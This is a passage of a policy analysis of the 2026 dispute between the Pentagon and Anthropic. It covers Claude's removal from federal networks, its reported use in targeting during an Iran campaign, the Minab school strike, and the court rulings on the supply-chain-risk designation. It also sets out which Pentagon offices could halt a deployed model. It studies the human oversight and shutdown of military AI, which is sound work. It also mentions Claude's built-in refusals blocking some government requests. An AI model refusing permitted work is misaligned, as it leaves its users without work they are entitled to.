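Civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools at its firewall. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. Employees in many of these offices had used Claude much like a website, so technicians could remove it by blocking access.

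The military began using Claude far more heavily the next day, when the American campaign against Iran started. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, but it is unclear how many were on targets Claude had helped find.

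On March 5, the Department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June, the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

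On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". According to the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported the end of all use on October 5. The article attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. The removal took about 220 days and ended roughly five weeks after the deadline.

To replace a model inside a larger system, engineers have to find every function that calls the old model, install the new one on the classified network and get it approved. They then rewrite the instructions they had adjusted to suit the old model and check that other software can still read the answers. Users have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Trade associations told the District Court that some contractors would have to re-engineer their products to keep their military contracts.

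The Department and its contractors ran Claude on computers they controlled and could probably have stopped it within hours, so the 220 days do not measure how long it takes to switch the model off. They kept it because they wanted to use it until they had a substitute. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months. In this case, the main obstacle to stopping the model was what the military would have lost by doing so.

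That makes it seem less likely that a safety official could halt an important model in wartime. Trump and Hegseth had publicly denounced Anthropic and had more power than any safety official would have, yet they chose to leave Claude running through the campaign. An engineer who wanted to stop Claude on the second day would have had to argue with a command that was receiving a new target every minute and a half.

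The reason for a halt may matter, though. The Department said it did not trust the supplier but did not claim that Claude was giving bad answers. If investigators had shown that the model confused clinics with barracks, commanders might have stopped using it for targeting the same day and kept it for other work, though nobody has yet had to make that decision in public.

The removal only partly supports the fourth view. Dependence on Claude delayed the order, as that view predicts. But the commands did not keep the model, and Maven, the system closest to combat, moved off it before some of the other systems did.

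A future removal should also be faster. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the Department now has several. The speed will also depend on how deeply people build those models into other software. GenAI.mil is mostly a separate tool so far. Vincent reported that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform in August. One official complained that it has no programming interface for other software to call the models. That limits what staff can do with the platform, but it also means the Department could drop a model from it with little rebuilding.

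### The Minab school strike

One strike in Iran hit a school in Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch asked for a war crimes investigation. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about reports that the military had used Claude in its targeting systems. He said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in the Minab strike, but that if it had, this would not have violated the company's two restrictions.

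No public evidence shows that Claude was involved. If it was, the cause could still be something else, such as an old database that listed the building as military, the way Palantir connected the model to its data, or a hurried human review. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, what information it received, what it answered and what the reviewers did next. That information would be on the military's networks, where Anthropic cannot see it.

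After an airliner crashes, the manufacturer normally helps to investigate, because its engineers know the aircraft best and other aircraft may have the same defect. Copies of a model are even more alike than aircraft, so if Claude made a mistake over Minab, every copy with the same weights could make it in similar circumstances. Anthropic would never have heard of the mistake, so it could not have warned other users or tested its next model for it. Not knowing about such mistakes weakens even the control that a developer keeps through new versions.

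Amodei's second remark shows how little the two restrictions cover. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not apply to a strike if a person approves each target, even if that person has a minute to decide and usually agrees with the model. The Department could have obeyed both restrictions and still used Claude to help choose a target that turned out to be a school. Preventing that error depends on the model's accuracy and the reviewers' care, and only the military can observe either in use.

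A developer could hold some safety authority over a delivered model if the Department reported serious failures to it. Cleared engineers could examine the relevant prompts and answers without learning the purpose of the operation. The Department might reasonably hesitate to give a supplier the records of a strike that others are calling a war crime, especially one it is fighting in court. Anthropic would also have an incentive to blame the data or the reviewers. An investigator inside the government, with access to the logs and authority to question the developer, would avoid both problems, as long as the command involved did not choose which logs the investigator received.

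## Whether a developer's contractual limits bind the military

Anthropic could neither monitor nor stop Claude on military networks, so its two limits depended mainly on its usage policy. The companies that supplied Claude to the Department had agreed to that policy, and nobody has produced evidence that the Department broke it. But a customer can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and in 2026 the Department also tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on its terms.

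### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

In July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. By then the Department had been using Claude Gov for four months under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and to let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

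Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these private negotiations stayed respectful throughout. The public tone was different. In January, Hegseth ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include the "any lawful use" clause, and news reports quoted him as saying that the Department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei made his case in a long essay and a newspaper interview.

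On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said on a Lawfare podcast that it was "completely insane" to treat one product as both indispensable and too dangerous to keep. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since carrying out either one would have hurt Anthropic. The second also suggests that Hegseth wanted Claude without limits more than he feared having it.

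Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that made boots for the Army from paying to use Claude to answer customer emails.

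The essay *All Lawful Use* notes that no American company had received this designation before. The formal version, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was narrower than Hegseth's post and concerned only the company's part in government contracts. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, the blogger thezvi thought this version would not do much damage to Anthropic or national security. Also on March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

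### The Michael memorandum

Michael's four-page written case against Anthropic is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. According to the District Court, it contains the government's entire rationale. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms restricted military operations more than the law did, that they therefore gave the company "an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

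He also described how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat. In his account, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it asked for a role in approving operations, when it took the dispute to the press, and when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Anthropic's statements to the press have no bearing on whether Claude works, and their inclusion in the memorandum became some of the best evidence for the company's free-speech claim. The complaint about the executive is also odd, because Michael wrote that the contract clearly permitted the operation, and Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic did not object to it. So the two sides agreed on what the contract meant in the only case where anyone is known to have asked.

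The Department's regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He explained that his office had taken over AI assessments after a 2025 reorganisation. His staff may well have understood AI better than the intelligence staff did, but a negotiator has a reason to find the other side's refusal dangerous. An assessor with no part in the talks might have asked Anthropic whether it could disable Claude during an operation, and the answer would have removed the memorandum's main argument.

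### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to bring two cases because different courts review them, according to Lawfare's coverage of one of the hearings. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that suppliers might put counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to agencies in general.

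| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Agencies' information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
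| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1, September 25 |

Both statutes require the Secretary to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Both also cover subcontracts, so the Department can stop an integrator from using the supplier's product in its work for the military.

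### Judge Lin's ruling

In the California case, the government no longer defended Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and conceded that no statute allowed it. Judge Rita Lin then ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, process and the definition of a supply chain risk.

A company proves retaliation under the First Amendment by showing that its protected speech was a substantial motive for a punishment harsh enough to silence an ordinary person. The government can still win if it shows it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found direct evidence of that motive in Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and in the memorandum's complaints about the press.

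The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic had refused the contract term. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, both restrictions had been in force for two years, during which nobody in the Department recorded a supply chain concern. Second, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so by their account signing would not have removed the danger. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

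The government must normally warn a company and let it respond before designating it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Lin held that a warning would have mattered, because the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected. She found no emergency that justified skipping the warning. Hegseth also allowed six months for the phase-out, which is hard to square with a claim of urgency.

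Lin held that the definition in section 3252 covers "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's openly stated terms. Otherwise, she reasoned, a Secretary could designate any supplier he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires.

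Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers but won the others. More important for military AI, Lin's order does not require the Department to accept Anthropic's limits. She set aside the designation and protected the company from punishment for defending those limits, but left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

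### The D.C. Circuit and the word "manipulate"

The other designation went before D.C. Circuit Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao. In April they declined to suspend it while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtained AI during a war. In September, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion and Henderson dissented.

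Katsas's majority opinion depends on how he defined two verbs in the statute. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's criticism of the ruling, he defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" a product and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow" a function. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain requests, so under these definitions it controls the product's design so as to decline to allow some of its functions, which is what the statute describes. Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

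Anthropic had argued that it could not alter a deployed model. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also relied on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and on the executive's question about the Maduro raid. He thought that question had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had given similar evidence much less weight. She noted that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, and that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the use the executive questioned.

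Henderson interpreted "manipulate" from the words around it. She took a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" to suggest that Congress meant deceptive acts by hostile people. Defenders of the majority can point out that the list also includes "extract data", which need not be malicious, and that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson for a different reason, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary instead of Congress's own statements, which showed what threats it had in mind.

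The majority's reading fits the statute's individual words but covers a very wide range of ordinary products. A vendor whose database program refuses a 501st user because the customer has paid for 500 also controls the program's design so as to decline to allow a function. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all the Department's AI suppliers would seem to meet the definition. Henderson wrote that on this view a contractor who enforces restrictions the Department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

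The majority could reply that meeting the definition is only the first step, and that the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the judges reviewed those findings deferentially. On milder measures, they accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. The best practical argument for the exclusion is that cancelling the Department's own agreement would have left Claude inside the products of companies such as Palantir. Lin had observed that ordinary procurement rules also deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memorandum.

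The majority rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice because the company had since received the evidence and responded, and Hegseth had turned down its challenge on June 3. The judges reasoned that Anthropic therefore could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This inference is weak because Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February, and an official who has done that has more to lose by changing his mind than one who has not yet announced anything.

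### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts' rulings conflict little on the definition. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from nearly the same dates.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument. The Department had given Anthropic the $200 million agreement even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only after he refused the contract term. The majority concluded that the refusal, not the speech, caused the exclusion. Henderson did not address free speech because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no power to act.

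Each court has the better argument about a different part of what happened. In his ultimatum, Hegseth offered to leave Anthropic alone if it accepted "all lawful uses", which is strong evidence that he would not have designated a company that signed. But Anthropic's refusal of a contract term cannot explain why he tried to cut it off from every military contractor's private business, or why the president's order covered agencies that have nothing to do with war. Lin reviewed those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713.

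Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the required notice on the strength of one conclusory sentence about urgency, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
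- The Constitution requires notice before such a designation unless the government shows a specific need for haste, so Anthropic received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
- The majority found no retaliation despite what Hegseth himself had written about the company's ideology.

The court had not ruled by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would take the case. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are weak support for a forecast without a count of the petitions the court turned down. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic before the panel and one supported the government. This shows how alarmed other contractors and former officials were, but it is weak evidence of how the judges will vote. The exclusion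 remains in effect until the court acts.

### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. In its published account of the agreement, OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety mechanisms. If the contract matches that account, OpenAI "manipulates" its product, as the D.C. Circuit defines the word, more directly than Anthropic did. The Department nevertheless did not designate OpenAI.

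If an OpenAI filter blocked a lawful request that a commander considered urgent, the Department could object that this breaks the promise to allow lawful uses. OpenAI could answer that it has discretion over its filters. The published extracts do not settle who would win.

OpenAI amended its terms within days of signing. The company says the new wording prohibits the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that relies on personal data bought from companies. Amodei and Michael had disagreed about a closely related subject. The word "intentional" still leaves room for analysts to collect information about Americans while looking for foreigners.

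Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might believe in good faith that existing law and Department guidelines protected it, while the Department was content because "we can change the guidelines". OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That is a good answer if the full text of the contract supports it. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called its protections "safety theater" in an internal message, which the District Court quotes from a press report.

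Google's terms are known only from press reports. The contract reportedly uses soft wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, requires Google to adjust filters on request, and gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations.

| Supplier | Limits in the terms | Control of filters | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the break | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | None that could intervene in Claude Gov | Court records |
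| OpenAI | Lawful uses, with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI, by its own account | The company's statements and extracts |
| Google | "Not intended for" similar uses, and no veto | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Press reports |
| The eight companies named in May, OpenAI and Google among them | "Lawful operational use" | Mostly unknown | The Department's press release |

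The limits seem to have weakened as the Department gained alternatives. OpenAI obtained its surveillance clause just after the Department had broken with the only frontier developer on its most highly classified networks. Google's April contract used vaguer language, and in May the Department announced eight suppliers with a single phrase covering them all. However, the May contracts may contain clauses that the press release omits, and Google may never have asked for firmer wording.

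Civilian agencies could soon make similar demands. MacCleery (2026), in *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage*, reported that the administration issued draft guidelines in March that would require every AI company working with the federal government to make the same concessions as Anthropic or lose the business. If such rules took effect, a developer could no longer sell to the Treasury on terms the Department had rejected.

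### What a limit is worth

Few suppliers would copy Anthropic, because they could lose much more than they would earn. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and the company estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. If the loss were $2 billion, a 5 percent chance of it would offset a year's income from the agreement. Much of the estimated loss came from Hegseth's ban on dealing with contractors, which the government has stopped defending. But even if the remaining exclusion cost only $500 million, a 20 percent chance of it would have the same effect.

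According to Henderson, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This risk is greatest for a developer that sells to the military and attaches conditions. A developer that accepts every lawful use has nothing to refuse, and one that does not sell to the military has no product in the Department's systems to exclude. Thayer accepts that developers are free to decline the Department's business, but that freedom does not help a developer that wants to supply the military and warn it about particular uses.

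Enforcing a limit is also difficult for a company that keeps its contract. If Anthropic had somehow learned of a breach, its claim might have been against the partner that had accepted the policy, and that partner would have been reluctant to offend the Department. A company that sues the government directly for breach of contract can usually recover money but cannot get a court order forcing the government to comply. Much of the evidence would also be classified. In Feaver's terms, both the chance of detection and the penalty are low.

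A written limit can still influence people before any breach. An integrator that has promised not to use a model for mass surveillance has a reason not to build that function, and a Department lawyer who doubts a proposed use can cite the clause without arguing about ethics. The customer also has to ask for a limit to be removed, which is how Congress and the public learned that the Department wanted these two gone. Anthropic's restrictions may have had all these effects for two years, though nobody can tell how often the Department would otherwise have done what they prohibited.

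The D.C. Circuit's ruling may push developers towards the weaker kind of limit. Katsas relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so a developer that wants to avoid the same outcome could put a restriction only in the contract. Commanders would then face fewer unexpected refusals, but the limit would depend entirely on a customer that the developer cannot observe. Even this might not protect the developer, because section 4713 also mentions the "distribution" and "maintenance" of a product, and the Department could use those words against a developer that withheld its next model over a broken promise.

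## Who inside the Pentagon could stop a model today

When a restriction exists only in a contract and the developer cannot check compliance, the Department's own officials have to enforce it. They are also the only people who can catch a model's mistakes in classified work. Several of these officials can block a model before it enters service, but far fewer can withdraw one already in use.

Suppose an analyst discovers in the middle of a campaign that the model in Maven sometimes treats old satellite images as current, and so proposes targets in buildings that have since changed hands. The analyst could take the problem to any of these people:

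| Office | What it can do about a model already in use | Who can overrule or bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Advise, and require more tests of some weapons | The secretary |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Very little, since they certify autonomous weapons beforehand | The deputy secretary, by waiver |
| Chief Information Officer and authorizing officials | Restrict it or halt it | The secretary and deputy secretary |
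| Military lawyers | Advise | The commander, or a more senior lawyer |
| Super Intelligence Office | Advise the secretary, and change the programs it runs | The secretary and deputy secretary |
| Operational commander | Restrict it or halt it within the command | Superior commanders and the secretary |

### The testing director

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress made the office separate from the people who develop and buy weapons, and the director reports to both the secretary and Congress. A major weapons program cannot go into full production until the director has submitted a report on it. But the director only advises, so the secretary may go ahead even if the report is damning.

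The director has more say over how testing happens. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the office approves test plans for the largest weapons programs and any others under its oversight. It can also require new tests when a weapon's software changes. None of these powers lets it order a unit to stop using a system. If the director heard about Maven's old images, the office could at most investigate and tell the secretary.

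The office would also have few people to send. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying it did redundant work that the law did not require. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If five developers each released four models a year, and checking each model took six people one month, the work would occupy ten people full time. That is more than a fifth of the staff of an office that also oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles.

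### Directive 3000.09

The Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves open how much judgment is appropriate.

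Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify, among other things, that it has passed realistic tests, that operators can switch its functions off, that someone is monitoring for changes that could make it fail, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

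All three must agree, so on paper any one of them can block a weapon. They have real power to certify, but none of them has a job devoted to safety. Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, holds the research and engineering post. He therefore votes on whether an autonomous weapon may go into development, and his office also oversees testing during development. The Navy separates technical from programmatic authority to avoid this kind of overlap.

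Officials can also bypass a refusal. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. If the waiver is granted, a reviewer who objects has no further recourse under the directive. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers to the congressional defense committees, with its reasons and how long it expects each one to last.

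Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, if they fire only at objects and an operator can intervene. Michael's hardest case, a hypersonic barrage with 90 seconds to respond, could fit this exemption if the missiles were heading for a manned base. The exemption was in the Department's rules long before he raised the case with Anthropic.

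#### Targeting support

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Department could put Maven in that category, because Maven produces information and something else fires the missile.

The result would be much the same if the Department counted Maven as part of a weapon. The directive has a second category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may identify potential targets, show them to the operator and rank the ones the operator selects. These weapons must be tested, but they do not need the senior review.

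An officer who approves a list of 80 buildings has formally selected 80 individual targets, even if the model wrote the list and the officer spent a minute on each. If the officer instead tells a drone to attack any launcher of a certain type that it finds in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, because under the directive, choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. The senior review therefore covers the drone but not the list, although a model that mistakes old images for current ones could do more damage through the list. As far as outsiders know, the military used Claude in the Iran campaign to help draw up such lists.

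The directive describes how to get approval for weapons that attack with no further human input. Human judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to activate them. The text therefore does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive one "has always been in the loop".

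#### Replacing the model in an approved weapon

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. A new frontier model seems likely to meet that test, which would make the directive a fairly strong check on a Department that replaces its models every few months. But the armed service that owns the weapon decides whether to submit it for review. A working group with members from the testing, legal and AI offices can advise the service on that decision if asked.

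The directive describes no procedure for withdrawing an approval. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in line with its testing and approval, and must get a review before making any modification that requires one. So once a weapon is in service, it is mainly up to commanders to keep themselves within these limits.

#### The missing revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive by September 3. The update was still pending in late July (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), and no revised text had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

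Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written to Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or leave operators less room for judgment, and asked how the Department would limit the risks. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and believed the document could adapt to new technology. His confidence is reasonable for weapons whose failures commanders can see, but it offers little reassurance about the ranking of targets, which the 2023 version largely did not cover.

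### The Chief Information Officer

The authorization to operate applies to software like Maven, whether or not it counts as a weapon. The officials who grant it can restrict a system or revoke its authorization, and the Chief Information Officer (CIO) sets the rules they follow. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the current CIO, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" in August and that it took effect on September 8.

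The CIO's office is also the only one discussed here known to have ordered a frontier model off every military network. Its March order to remove Anthropic's products shows that the formal power exists and that the components eventually comply. But the office was carrying out the secretary's decision, which was based on the supplier rather than the model's performance.

An authorizing official who heard about the old images would find it hard to act alone, because the authorization deals with cybersecurity and the fault is in how well Maven does its job. The official could argue that the risk to the mission had become unacceptable, but the command would reply that losing Maven was the greater risk, and the official may well work for the same organisation. If the official revoked the authorization anyway, the secretary or deputy secretary could reverse the decision the same day.

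### Military lawyers

The Department's insistence on "all lawful uses" has made lawyers more important, because under that term their reading of the law is the only limit left. Directive 3000.09 requires them to review an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon under domestic law and the law of war when a service buys or modifies it. The Department's General Counsel coordinates this work for weapons that go to senior review. The three officials cannot properly approve a weapon until its legal review is complete, so a lawyer can at least hold up certification.

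Once a model is in use, lawyers advise commanders, who make the decisions. A legal adviser in a headquarters can warn that a proposed strike would be unlawful, and the commander has good reason to listen, because ignoring the warning could lead to prosecution. But a more senior lawyer may take a different view of the law.

Lawyers would also struggle to find the fault in Maven. An adviser who sees a building labelled as a barracks, with a recent date on the file, will judge the strike on that basis. If the label is wrong, the advice will be wrong for the actual building even though it is correct for the facts supplied. Lawyers have no testers of their own, so the quality of their advice depends on offices that are losing their capacity to test.

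### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new name changed neither the technology nor the law. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that its programs would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner".

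Directive 3000.09 gives the office an advisory job. It monitors and evaluates the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, advises the secretary, and issues guidance on how to test such AI. But the office also runs Maven, so it can presumably tell Palantir to switch off a function or change a model. That would make it the quickest route to getting the old images fixed. It would also be judging its own flagship program while the Department's leaders want more of the military to use Maven.

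The analyst might not know whom to call. In November the office's website listed only two people, Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven program and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven. Someone inside the Department probably knows who is, and reorganisations are often untidy, but Maven's users are spread across the military and many would look first at the website.

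### The January strategy

All these offices work under Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including those for testing, contracting and hiring. Directive 3000.09 is Department policy, so the board could apparently waive the directive's senior review, as the deputy secretary already can. It could apparently also waive much of the detailed procedure behind an authorization to operate, although federal law would still require agencies to secure their systems. The board cannot waive the testing director's report on a major program or the duty to tell Congress about waivers of the directive, because those are statutory.

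An official who refuses to approve a model under a waivable rule can now expect an appeal to a board whose purpose is to remove obstacles. The board may still uphold the refusal if the danger is plain enough. But many officials will consider the likely appeal before refusing, and some will approve the model with a mild condition instead.

The strategy's 30-day target for fielding new models also gives these officials a deadline for their decision. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy left how to meet the target to later guidance. Setting a deadline without a method favours whoever wants to go ahead, because testers who need a second month have to justify the delay, while nobody has to justify testing too little unless something goes wrong.

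### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump extended this approach to all national security agencies and replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars". Adoption means removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and giving staff the newest models without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source models from many suppliers to government work. Assurance means ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within law and policy. Accountability means that agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads must answer for compliance.

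#### The bar on vendors

The assurance pillar also contains the administration's answer to Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system on which troops depend. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" directly follows "modify" and may qualify only that verb, which would mean that a company must never be able to disable a system. It may instead qualify the whole list, which would allow a company to disable a system with the government's agreement, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it that way.

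The choice matters for a supplier such as OpenAI, which says it runs its models as a service, so it could turn them off. The memorandum asks that the supplier be unable to do this, and a contract can only forbid it. On the stricter reading, the copies of Claude that Anthropic delivered and could not access came closer to compliance than the arrangement that replaced them.

The memorandum directs agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. This rule also covers subcontracts, and an agency may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

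The bar has a sound purpose, since a commander should not lose a system in battle because a company changed its mind. But it also applies when a developer has found a dangerous fault. If engineers learned that their model could leak targeting data, they would need to know which official had the authority to act and persuade the government to do so before anyone could take the model offline.

#### Who is responsible for assurance

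The memorandum names no Pentagon official who could stop a model. It requires the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk. The secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the intelligence director must also submit standard methods for testing AI. The strategy and the methods were due in early October. The memorandum does not specify who will apply the methods to a particular model or what happens when a model fails.

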